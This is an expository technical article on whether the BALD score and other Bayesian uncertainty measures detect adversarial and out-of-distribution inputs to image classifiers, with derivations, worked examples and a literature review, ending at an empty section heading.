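# Do BALD and Other Uncertainty Scores Detect Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Inputs?

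## What the BALD score measures and what a detector needs

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) is a method for choosing which examples a person should label next to train a machine-learning model. It scores each candidate example, and the score is high when several plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions about it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed the method in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to reduce labelling. Researchers have since used the score as a detector too, treating a high score as a sign that an input is unlike the training data or that someone has tampered with it.

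### Choosing what to label

Unlabelled images and documents are plentiful, but labelling them often takes an expert's time. Active learning tries to use that time well by choosing which inputs to label. A model first trains on a small labelled set. An acquisition score then ranks a large pool of unlabelled inputs by how useful their labels would be. A person labels the few highest-ranked inputs, the model trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

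Houlsby and colleagues take "useful" to mean informative about the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (in a neural network, the weights). Bayesian training produces a posterior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings given the training data, rather than a single setting. If the posterior is broad, many different versions of the model still fit the data. The best example to label is therefore the one whose label should narrow the posterior most.

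They measure narrowness with Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p ln p for a set of probabilities p. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and greatest when every outcome is equally likely. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Calculating the narrowing directly is rarely practical. A network can have millions of parameters, the entropy of a distribution over them is usually intractable, and the calculation would need a fresh posterior for every candidate under every label it might receive. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by noting that the expected narrowing is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric: whatever the label would reveal about the parameters, the parameters would reveal exactly as much about the label. The whole calculation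 can therefore move from the space of parameters to the much smaller space of labels, and a single posterior serves for all candidates:

I(y; w | x) = H[mean prediction] − mean of H[each prediction]

Here x is the input, y its unknown label, w the parameters and H the entropy, and both means are over the posterior. The term H[mean prediction] is the total entropy, which is the entropy of the probabilities averaged across all plausible models. Papers also call it predictive entropy or total uncertainty. The subtracted term is the expected entropy, which is the average of the entropies of the individual models' predictions. The difference is the BALD score, which many papers call mutual information or epistemic uncertainty.

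The last of these names comes from a common reading of the formula. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty from lack of knowledge. It arises when there is too little data to determine the parameters well, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness or ambiguity in the labels, and no amount of data removes it. For example, the best possible forecast for a fair coin is still 50/50 after a million tosses. On this reading, the expected entropy is the aleatoric part of the total and the BALD score is the epistemic part. This convention is disputed. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the score only estimates the uncertainty that more data would remove, and can estimate it badly.

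BALD subtracts the part of total entropy that comes from label noise because a score that uses total entropy alone can keep selecting inputs that are inherently noisy. Houlsby and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset that had a block of randomly labelled points on the decision boundary (the inputs where the averaged prediction is tied between its two leading classes). Selecting by total entropy did poorly there because it ignores how much of the uncertainty is noise. When labels have no noise, the two rules select the same inputs. Total entropy did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets in the same study, which Houlsby and colleagues attribute to those datasets being mostly noise-free.

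Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, brought the score to neural networks for images. They started with 20 labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and added ten at a time, averaging over three runs. To reach 5% test error, random selection needed 835 labelled images, total entropy 355 and BALD 335. A simpler rule, which picks the inputs whose leading class has the lowest averaged probability, needed 295. So nearly all of BALD's reduction in labels on these clean digits came from using some measure of uncertainty, and very little from the subtraction that distinguishes it from total entropy. In a separate comparison after 1,000 labels, total entropy had a slightly lower error than BALD, 1.74% against 1.80%.

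Their other test, on photographs of skin lesions, is closer to the case BALD was meant for. Choosing which images to label by BALD score led to better separation of malignant from benign lesions, with fewer labels, than choosing them at random. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD may have avoided near-identical images with contradictory labels, but this is conjecture because they did not run total entropy on the lesions for comparison.

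### Where the plausible models come from

Nobody can average over every setting of a large network's weights, so in practice the two means in the formula are taken over a handful or a few dozen sampled models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the ways to get these models, four of which matter most here.

- MC dropout runs one trained network many times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and treats each run as a separate model.
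- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that start training from different random weights.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained set of weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss curves there, and draws samples from it (usually for the last layer only).
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and records its position at intervals; given enough time the records follow the true posterior, at a cost that mostly confines the method to serving as a reference.

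The choice of sampling method matters because BALD measures only disagreement among the sampled models. With a single ordinary network, the mean prediction is that network's own prediction, so the two terms cancel and the score is exactly zero for every input. Sampling several models that are too similar can also lower the score. MC dropout stays close to one solution of the training problem, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. Networks in a deep ensemble reach distinct solutions and so differ more. BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights, but their predictions were nearly identical and it detected unfamiliar inputs poorly. A low score may therefore mean that the training data determine the prediction, or only that the sampled models are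 similar.

### Three inputs to a two-class model

A small calculation shows what the score measures. Suppose sampled versions of a two-class model give the following probabilities for class 1. All entropies are in nats.

| Probabilities for class 1 | Mean | Total entropy | Expected entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99, half give 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
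| Half give 0.99, half give 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.003 |

Total entropy is the same when all models give 0.5 as when half give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Both inputs lie on the decision boundary and have the highest total entropy possible with two classes. They differ in how much a label would help identify which models are right. If all models give 0.5, each predicts either label equally well, so the label does not change the posterior. In the split case, if the label turns out to be class 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the models that gave 0.99 from half of the total to 99%.

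The score is high only when the models are confident and disagree. If half of the models gave 0.51 and the other half 0.49, the BALD score would be about 0.0002, even though counting each model's top-ranked class would show the same even split as before. Houlsby and colleagues make this point against an older method, query by committee, which counts votes this way and so ignores how confident each model is.

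A classifier computes unbounded numbers called logits and then converts them into probabilities. In a two-class model, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4.6 to 0.99 and a logit of −4.6 to 0.01. Gal and colleagues describe high-scoring inputs as those whose logits vary widely from one sampled model to the next. That is right for the split input, but variation in the logits produces a high score only when it leads the models to different predictions. At the input where the models give 0.99 and 0.97, the logits are 4.6 and 3.5, yet the probabilities differ by only 0.02. The farther an input lies from the decision boundary, the less a given difference in logits changes the probabilities.

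The input with 0.99 and 0.97 is hard for a detector because both scores are low and very different inputs can produce the same probabilities. It could be an ordinary example that the model classifies correctly, an ordinary example that every sampled model gets wrong for the same reason, a picture of something that belongs to neither class, or an image that an attacker has adjusted until the models agreed on the wrong answer. A score computed only from the probabilities must give all of these the same value. A different set of sampled models would not help if their average stayed at 0.98. Smith and Gal point out that the BALD score can never exceed the total entropy, since the expected entropy that the formula subtracts is never negative. An average prediction of 0.98 therefore caps the score at 0.098.

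### What a detector has to tell apart

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) includes both unseen classes and unseen scenarios in this category. A classifier of handwritten digits cannot correctly label a photograph of a shoe, because none of its ten classes fits, but it may well recognize a blurred digit from a poor scanner. Some benchmarks test unseen classes by mixing in images from another dataset, while others test unseen scenarios by applying noise, blur and similar corruptions to familiar images at increasing severity.

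An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Smith and Gal note that the term has no precise definition. The most common definition requires the altered input to be close to a real one by some mathematical distance, and the model to give the wrong class a high probability. They distinguish adversarial examples from a related kind of input, meaningless patterns that a network classifies with confidence. These patterns are far from all training data by any reasonable measure, whereas an adversarial image may look unaltered to a person. Attacks also tend to lower the uncertainty scores as a side effect, because raising the probability of a wrong class eventually makes the prediction confident. This lowers the total entropy, which is the upper limit on the BALD score.

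Detection studies mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case, such as an OOD image, above a random negative one, such as an ordinary test image. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negatives above positives. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not show where to set the threshold for an alarm. It also depends on which positives and negatives the experimenter chose.

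Selective prediction instead aims to reduce mistakes among the answers a model gives, by letting it decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) formalises this by sorting the test inputs by uncertainty, withholding a growing share of them and averaging the loss over all the shares. The calculation does not use information about where an input came from.

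A single score is often used to judge whether a label would teach the model something, whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, and whether an input came from outside the training distribution. These questions can have different answers even in ordinary cases. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 may be typical of the training distribution, yet the prediction is wrong about half the time and the label teaches the model almost nothing. A blurred digit that the model reads correctly is from outside the training distribution, but the prediction is right. The photograph of the shoe is also from outside the distribution, but any digit the model assigns to it is wrong, and the labeller has no valid label to give.

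Hofman and colleagues found the same separation in experiments. They compared a family of measures that all split total uncertainty into two parts, as the entropy formula does, but start from different loss functions. For selective prediction, the best measure was total uncertainty based on the same loss used to score mistakes. For detecting OOD inputs, the BALD score worked best. For active learning, which Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD for, it did worse than a cruder measure that depends only on whether the sampled models rank the same class first. The comparison gives some support to using BALD as a detector, although the best measure in the family may still detect OOD inputs poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole family, arguing that being uncertain about an input is different from the input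 being OOD.

Adversarial examples fall under two of the questions at once. The prediction is wrong by definition, and nobody would have drawn the input from the training distribution, even though it may differ from a training image by less than a person can see. A detector could in principle catch it for either reason, but the attacker can choose an input on which the score is low.

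## Calculating the score near and far from a decision boundary

In a two-class model, the BALD score depends mainly on the mean probability p that the sampled models give to class 1 and the standard deviation σ of their logits. Depending on these two values, the score can be highest on the decision boundary or nearly zero there. An attacker can use this relationship to search for an input with a low score.

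### From the spread of the logits to the score

Let h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) be the entropy of a two-class prediction. Plotted against p, h is a dome, with a height of zero at 0 and 1 and a peak of 0.693 at 0.5. Averaging over points spread along a dome gives a lower height than the dome has at their average position, and the BALD score, total entropy minus expected entropy, is that shortfall. For a small spread, the shortfall is half the curvature of the dome times the variance of the points. The second derivative of h is −1/(p(1−p)), so

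BALD ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1−p)),

where Var(p) is the variance of the probability across the sampled models. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that this is the leading term of the score when the training set is large and the true labelling rule is one that the model could learn. They credit the two-class version to David MacKay's work of 1992.

The variance of the probability depends in turn on the variance of the logit. The curve that converts logits into probabilities has slope p(1−p), so a small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1−p) times as much. Hence Var(p) ≈ p²(1−p)²σ², and substituting this gives

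BALD ≈ ½ p(1−p) σ².

*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) reaches a similar result in parameter space, where it approximates the score by the logarithm of a determinant. For one input to a logistic regression, this reduces to ½ ln(1 + p(1−p)σ²), which is never more than ½ p(1−p)σ² and almost equal to it when σ is small.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 at every input. The score is then 0.031 on the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and 0.011 where p is 0.9. It peaks on the boundary because p(1−p) is largest there. Now suppose that plentiful labels near the boundary have reduced σ there to 0.1, while σ is still 0.5 where p is 0.9. The score on the boundary drops to 0.001, a ninth of the score where p is 0.9. A low score on the boundary therefore requires a well-determined logit, which subtracting the expected entropy does not guarantee.

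The approximation fails when σ is large. Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that avoids this problem for logits with a Gaussian distribution. They worked with probit models, which convert the logit m into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution Φ instead of the logistic curve. In nats, for a logit with mean m and standard deviation s, their formula is

BALD ≈ h(Φ(m/√(s²+1))) − ln 2 · C/√(s²+C²) · exp(−m²/(2(s²+C²))), with C² = (π ln 2)/2.

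*Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) adapts it to logistic regression by multiplying the logit by a constant. The table compares both formulas with numerical integration for an input on the decision boundary, using √(π/8) as the constant.

| σ of the logit | ½ p(1−p)σ² | Rescaled probit formula | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
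| 1 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 0.474 | 0.451 |

At σ = 5, the simple formula gives a value above 0.693, the upper limit for a two-class score. The formula is useful only for inputs on which the sampled models roughly agree.

Errors in σ matter more than errors in the formula. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information a learner loses on a cancer dataset when it picks its next example with an approximate score. Using their formula for the expected entropy lost 0.16% of the information available from the best candidate. Replacing the full posterior with a Laplace approximation lost about 41%, and replacing it with expectation propagation, a more careful Gaussian approximation, lost about 7%.

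### Overlapping classes and empty gaps

If an input's logit is a free parameter, unaffected by labels elsewhere, each label on that input carries information p(1−p) about the logit. With labels from n people, σ² is therefore roughly 1/(n p(1−p)). Substituting this into the approximation cancels the p(1−p) and gives a score of about 1/(2n). On the decision boundary, 16 labels give σ = 0.5 and a score of 0.031, while 400 labels give σ = 0.1. An input with p = 0.9 and 16 labels also scores 0.031, because its labels are less informative about the logit and leave σ at 0.83. In a model this flexible, the score depends on the number of nearby labels and not on how close the input is to the boundary.

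Logistic regression is less flexible, because every label helps to fix the same few weights. The score shrinks at a similar rate, though. Jain and Bates show that it falls in proportion to 1/n at any given input as the training set size n grows, assuming that the model can represent the truth. Where two classes overlap, the total entropy on the boundary stays at 0.693 however many labels are added. The expected entropy rises towards 0.693 as the sampled models converge on an even split, so the BALD score goes to zero. The block of randomly labelled points in Houlsby and colleagues' artificial dataset is an example.

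The scores behave very differently when there is an empty gap between the classes. Suppose every training example left of 0 belongs to class 0, every one right of 1 belongs to class 1, and there are none in between. Let each sampled model be a sharp threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly over the gap. At the midpoint, half of the models are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, so the expected entropy is zero and the BALD score is 0.693, the maximum. The score falls to 0.562 a quarter of the way across the gap and to zero at either edge. A label at the midpoint would rule out half of the possible thresholds and so provide ln 2 (0.693) nats of information. Houlsby and colleagues note more generally that, with a uniform prior and noise-free labels, the entropy of the posterior is the logarithm of the volume of models that still fit the data.

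*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the overlap to several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the gap to doctors who contradict one another. The difference is useful for detection because an input in the gap is unlike any training example, while an ambiguous input in the overlap may be typical of the training data.

The calculation for the gap assumes that the sampled models have thresholds in different positions. If training moves all the thresholds towards the middle of the gap, only a narrow strip will have a high score and most of the gap will have a low one. Heiss and colleagues list several ordinary training choices that change how much the members of an ensemble disagree, including batch size, learning rate, weight decay and whether each member trains on a resampled copy of the data. Practitioners usually set these without considering disagreement,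 so there is no reason to expect σ to have the right value. Their method corrects σ after training. It keeps the mean logit at each input and multiplies each model's deviation from that mean by a constant. This constant is chosen on validation data, together with a second one that rescales all the logits. If the second constant is left at 1, doubling the deviations roughly quadruples every small score. This changes the score at which an alarm should trigger but barely changes the ranking of inputs.

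### Moving far from the data

A common expectation is that disagreement grows with distance from the training data, so that a distant input has a high score. Bayesian logistic regression is simple enough to check this exactly. Its logit is a weighted sum of the input's features, w·x, with a posterior over the weights w. (A constant term would make no difference far away.)

Start at some input x and move outwards along a ray, multiplying x by a growing factor δ. Each sampled model's logit is multiplied by the same factor. A model with a positive logit at the start becomes certain of class 1, and a model with a negative logit becomes certain of class 0. The expected entropy therefore goes to zero, and the BALD score becomes equal to the total entropy. That depends only on how many models end up on each side. If the posterior is Gaussian, the share that ends up certain of class 1 is Φ(z), where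 z is the mean of the logit divided by its standard deviation. Both grow in proportion to δ, so z stays the same all along the ray and

BALD → h(Φ(z)).

The limit is 0.693 for z = 0, 0.437 for z = 1, 0.109 for z = 2 and 0.010 for z = 3. Distance alone does not raise the score, which ends up high or low depending on the direction.

For example, suppose a model has two features with independent weights. After training, the first weight is 3 ± 1 and the second is 0 ± 1. Far out along the second feature, the models split evenly between the two classes and the score approaches 0.693. Far out along the first, z is 3 and the score approaches 0.010. Along the diagonal between them, z is 2.1 and the score approaches 0.086. Inputs in all three directions can be equally far from the training data.

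The score can even fall as an input moves away from the data. On the ray with z = 3, an input with a mean logit of 3 and σ = 1 scores about 0.029, and one ten times farther out scores 0.010. An ordinary input on the decision boundary with σ = 0.5 scores about 0.03, so a detector that ranks by BALD would place it above an input arbitrarily far out on this ray. Along the boundary, the score instead rises with σ, from 0.094 at σ = 1 to 0.451 at σ = 5, and approaches 0.693.

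An expected entropy of zero normally means that the labels have no noise. Heiss and colleagues warn against this interpretation far from the data, where each model's certainty is a by-product of extrapolation. They suggest treating a score as high if it exceeds the score for models whose predictions are spread evenly over all possible class probabilities, and distinguishing little among higher scores. With two classes, this threshold is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. A distant input then has a high score only if the mean of its logit is less than about 1.7 standard deviations from zero.

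### How far this carries over to neural networks

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function of the input, plus a constant, within each. Any ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from that point on the network behaves like logistic regression. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that a single network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, under a mild condition on the weights. Dividing all the logits by a constant, the standard correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this.

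Averaging the predictions of several networks can prevent certainty far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Using a linear approximation to the network, they show that the confidence of the averaged prediction approaches a limit strictly below 1, even if only the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution. Their theorems concern the averaged prediction, and so total entropy. But by the result for single networks, each sampled network becomes certain far from the data, so any total entropy that remains must come from disagreement between networks, which BALD measures.

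This guarantee is weak for a detector because a confidence strictly below 1 can still be very high. In the logistic example with z = 3, the limiting confidence is 0.9987 and the BALD score is 0.010. A wider prior on the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also lowers confidence on and around that data.

In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining overconfidence to the constant ratio z. With finitely many ReLUs, the mean of the logit grows linearly with distance and its variance grows quadratically, so the standard deviation also grows linearly. They add a random function built from infinitely many ReLUs, whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation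 then outgrows the mean, z falls to zero, and the averaged prediction becomes uniform over the classes. For two classes, the ray formula then gives the maximum BALD score, 0.693, but the score rises with distance only because of the added function.

An ensemble can give uniform predictions and still have a BALD score near zero. Hein and colleagues also study radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example the bumps vanish, and each network gives every class nearly the same probability. The total entropy of an ensemble of such networks would be near its maximum there, but the BALD score would be near zero because the members would all make nearly the same predictions. The same would apply to an ensemble whose members have all learned to give uniform predictions on noise images through the training method that Hein and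 colleagues recommend. The BALD score measures distance from the data only if the individual models make confident predictions far from the data and those predictions differ.

Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so no image can move indefinitely far along a ray, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training images in content without having larger pixel values. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that when an image classifier receives an unfamiliar image, the activations feeding its last layer tend to be smaller than for familiar images, in unusual combinations, or both. They attribute this to the network having learned to respond to the features that distinguish its training classes, few of which appear in an unfamiliar image.

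Smaller activations can raise total entropy while lowering the BALD score. Consider a network with a posterior over the last layer only, and an input with a mean logit of 3 and σ = 1. Its total entropy is 0.252 and its BALD score is 0.029. If all the activations shrink to a tenth, the mean logit becomes 0.3 and σ becomes 0.1. The total entropy rises to 0.682, close to its maximum, while the BALD score falls to 0.001. Total entropy would therefore be the better detector of unfamiliar images that shrink the activations in this way. An unusual combination of activations could reverse this result if it depends on weights that the training data left undetermined, because σ would then be larger. The ray calculation cannot show which effect is stronger in real images.

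### What a confident wrong answer does to the score

The BALD score cannot exceed total entropy, so an attack that drives the averaged prediction of a two-class model to 0.99 caps the score at h(0.99) = 0.056. The score reaches that cap only if one model in a hundred is certain of the other class and the rest are certain of the attacker's choice. If the models disagree more modestly, with logits that vary by σ = 0.5, the score is about 0.001.

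With more classes the cap is a little higher, at 0.078 for ten classes and 0.125 for a thousand, because the remaining 1% of the probability can be divided among them. For any number of classes, a detector with a fixed threshold cannot flag an input whose confidence is above a certain level, whichever models are sampled. An attacker who knows the threshold can calculate that level in advance.

The cap depends on the average over all the sampled models, though, and an attack may fool only some of them. The BALD score is highest for these partly successful attacks. Suppose an attacker designs an image against one member of a five-network ensemble. That network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other four still give it 0.01. The averaged probability is then 0.206 and the BALD score is 0.453, so the image stands out even though the ensemble classifies it correctly. If the attack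 carries over to all five networks, each gives the wrong class 0.99 and the score is zero.

The score also depends on how far the attacker goes. Some attacks stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary. The cap there is near 0.693 and does not constrain the score, so the score depends on σ, which can be small if training examples surround the boundary or large if the attack has moved the image into a gap in the training data.

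### Variance as a substitute for BALD

Several detection studies measure the variance of the class probabilities across the sampled models instead of using entropies. Smith and Gal gave a reason why this should behave like BALD. When they replaced the logarithm in the entropy formula with the first term of its series, ln p ≈ p − 1, the BALD score became the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, with every class weighted equally.

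Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the whole entropy function around the mean prediction instead. Each class k then contributes Var(p_k)/(2μ_k), where μ_k is the mean probability of that class, and the contributions add up to approximately the BALD score. The contributions are meant to show which classes the models disagree about. In diagnosing eye disease, for example, confusing two harmless grades matters less than confusing a harmless grade with a sight-threatening one.

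With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so they have the same variance V. Smith and Gal's equally weighted sum is 2V. Toure and Stephens' weighted sum is V/(2p(1−p)), the expression this section began with. The two sums are equal on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. Toure and Stephens' sum is 2.8 times as large as Smith and Gal's at p = 0.9, and about 25 times as large at p = 0.99.

The weighting compensates for a limit on the variance. A probability with a mean of 0.01 has a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the logits vary, because it cannot fall below zero and can only rarely be large. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression, where "boundary" means the edge of the set of possible predictions, at which some class has a probability of zero. The model is most confident there, unlike at a decision boundary.

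In terms of the logit, the equally weighted sum is 2p²(1−p)²σ² and the weighted sum is ½ p(1−p)σ². With σ = 0.5 at every input, both are 0.031 on the decision boundary. At p = 0.9, the equally weighted sum is 0.004 and the weighted sum is 0.011. Plain variance therefore drops even more than BALD away from the decision boundary, and is more likely to miss confident predictions whose logits vary.

In these expressions, whether BALD is lowest or highest at p = 0.5 depends on which variance is held fixed. Jain and Bates emphasise that for a given variance of the probability, the score is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as the true label becomes more certain. For a given variance of the logit, the score is highest at p = 0.5. Both statements are correct because the same variation in the probability requires much more variation in the logit at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

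The weighted sum is inaccurate when a few models dissent strongly from a confident majority. If 99 models in 100 are certain of one class and the last is certain of the other, BALD is at its cap of 0.056, but the weighted sum is 0.5. Toure and Stephens provide a check for such cases, based on how lopsided the distribution of each probability is, and treat a value above 0.3 as a warning. In this example, the value for the less likely class is about 33. The check does not detect every failure. When half of the models give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the distribution is symmetrical and the check returns zero, even though the weighted sum is 0.480 and BALD is 0.637.

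## Arguments about whether the score answers the detector's question

Researchers can calculate when the BALD score is high, but they disagree about whether a high score is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar or altered.

### The case for BALD

The BALD score is high only when plausible models disagree, so its users expect it to be low for ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and high where the training data have not constrained the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* quotes a 2017 statement of this expectation by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, who wrote that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not.

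A developer can also compute the score without any examples of what the detector should catch. Li and colleagues tested two methods that rely on such examples. The first, outlier exposure, also trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on an extra set of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this improved the detection of most unseen kinds of image. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the extra images, and it cut accuracy on shifted versions of the ten familiar classes by more than 10%. The second method adds a class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.

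Experiments partly support the claim that BALD leaves out ambiguity. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, degraded two image datasets by shrinking the pictures, at one setting to 3×3 pixels. The expected entropy rose, while the BALD score stayed very low and nearly constant, except with a Laplace approximation on handwritten digits. They count the nearly constant score as a fault because they expected noisier data to increase uncertainty about the model too, but it is an advantage for a detector that should ignore noise.

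Their test with rectangles is harder to interpret. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. With a deep ensemble, the added uncertainty appeared mainly as expected entropy. With a Laplace approximation, most of it appeared as BALD. Either result is defensible, because a near-square is ambiguous, which should raise expected entropy, and also lies in the gap between the two well-separated training classes, which should raise BALD. On random polygons, which belong to neither class, BALD rose with both methods.

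### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer and colleagues object that the score measures divergence between models more than ignorance. Complete ignorance about a two-class input is commonly represented by a uniform belief, in which every probability of class 1 between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The total entropy is then 0.693 nats and the expected entropy is 0.5. Their difference is the BALD score, 0.193, which Heiss and colleagues suggest as a threshold.

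Now suppose the learner has found out that the label is not random, but not which label is right. It puts half of its belief on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1, as at the midpoint of an empty gap between classes, so the score is 0.693, the maximum. The learner knows more than before, since it has ruled out every probability in between, yet its score is 3.6 times as high.

The uniform case also casts doubt on the claim that subtracting expected entropy removes only ambiguity. The subtraction removes 72% of the total entropy as if it were label noise, although the learner has no evidence of noise. Wimmer and colleagues point out that expected entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the real noise, and that this estimate is unreliable whenever the posterior is broad.

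How much this hurts a detector depends on the inputs it has to compare. The detector would rank ignorance below conflict, but it should flag both, because ignorance's score of 0.193 is still far above the roughly 0.03 of an input on a well-sampled decision boundary. However, a threshold above 0.193 would miss inputs about which the model has learned nothing.

### Which axioms fail

Wimmer and colleagues generalise the objection by listing properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. They conclude that BALD violates three of them:

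- The measure should be greatest for a uniform belief.
- It should rise, or at least not fall, when a belief spreads out around the same mean.
- It should stay the same when a belief shifts to a new mean without changing its spread.

The comparison above shows that BALD is not highest for a uniform belief. BALD also changes when a belief shifts without changing width. Numerical integration gives 0.027 nats (0.039 bits) for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.030 nats (0.043 bits) for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Wimmer and colleagues report a larger difference, 0.04 against 0.08 bits.

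BALD rises when a belief spreads out around the same mean, so the claim that it doesn't is wrong. The total entropy depends only on the mean, so it stays the same. The expected entropy falls because entropy is concave, and BALD, which is the difference between the two, therefore grows. The counterexample offered for the claim moves from a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform belief, which also changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50. Even then, BALD rises from 0.168 to 0.193.

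The requirement about spreading also conflicts with the one about uniform beliefs. If we start from a uniform belief and move each probability p to 1 with chance p and to 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same and the belief becomes an even split between 0 and 1. Any measure that always rises with spreading, as BALD does, must therefore give the split belief a higher value than the uniform one, which violates the requirement about uniform beliefs.

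### The reply that the loss decides

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that such axioms constrain the choice of loss function (the penalty for a prediction, given the outcome) rather than the uncertainty measure. They argue that the choice of loss determines the measure.

Their derivation draws an outcome from one of the sampled models and uses the loss to score the true probabilities against that outcome. Averaged over outcomes and models, this penalty has exactly three parts:

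average penalty = gap between the mean prediction and the truth + disagreement among the models + average entropy of the models

Under log loss, the penalty for an outcome is −ln p, where p is the outcome's probability under the true distribution. The disagreement is then the BALD score, and the average entropy is the expected entropy. Under squared loss, the disagreement is the variance of the probability, which stays the same when a belief shifts.

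So the requirement about shifts depends on the loss. Alamri and colleagues explain that log loss stretches the scale of probabilities near 0 and 1. The intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85 are equally wide in probability, but they are 1.69 and 1.94 wide in logits. Shifts in logits still change BALD, because the score for a given spread of logits is highest at p = 0.5. For small spreads, the scale on which shifts leave BALD unchanged is 2 arcsin √p, which stretches the ends less than logits do.

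The reply does not work for uniform beliefs. Under squared loss, a uniform belief has a variance of 1/12 and the split belief 1/4, so the order is the same as with BALD. The order is also the same under every strictly proper loss, meaning any loss that is minimized in expectation only by reporting one's true probabilities. This is because each such loss has a dome-shaped entropy curve, so spreading a belief out around the same mean always lowers the average entropy.

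Anyone who wants ignorance to have the highest score therefore needs a measure from outside this family. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) argue that a single probability distribution cannot separate ignorance from a firm belief that all outcomes are equally likely, so they use lower and upper probabilities instead. Their measure satisfies several of the published axioms, but they tested it on selective prediction, which does not show whether it detects unfamiliar inputs.

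Alamri and colleagues' formula also includes an error that BALD does not measure. Suppose that the correct probability of a class is 0.01 and an attack has led every sampled model to give it 0.99. The average penalty is 4.56 nats. The gap between the mean prediction and the truth accounts for 4.50 of this, the expected entropy accounts for 0.06, and BALD contributes nothing. The gap is the part that matters most for detecting adversarial examples, but nobody can compute it without knowing the truth, and Alamri and colleagues treat it as an external check on the model instead of a form of uncertainty.

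### BALD as an estimate of what more data would do

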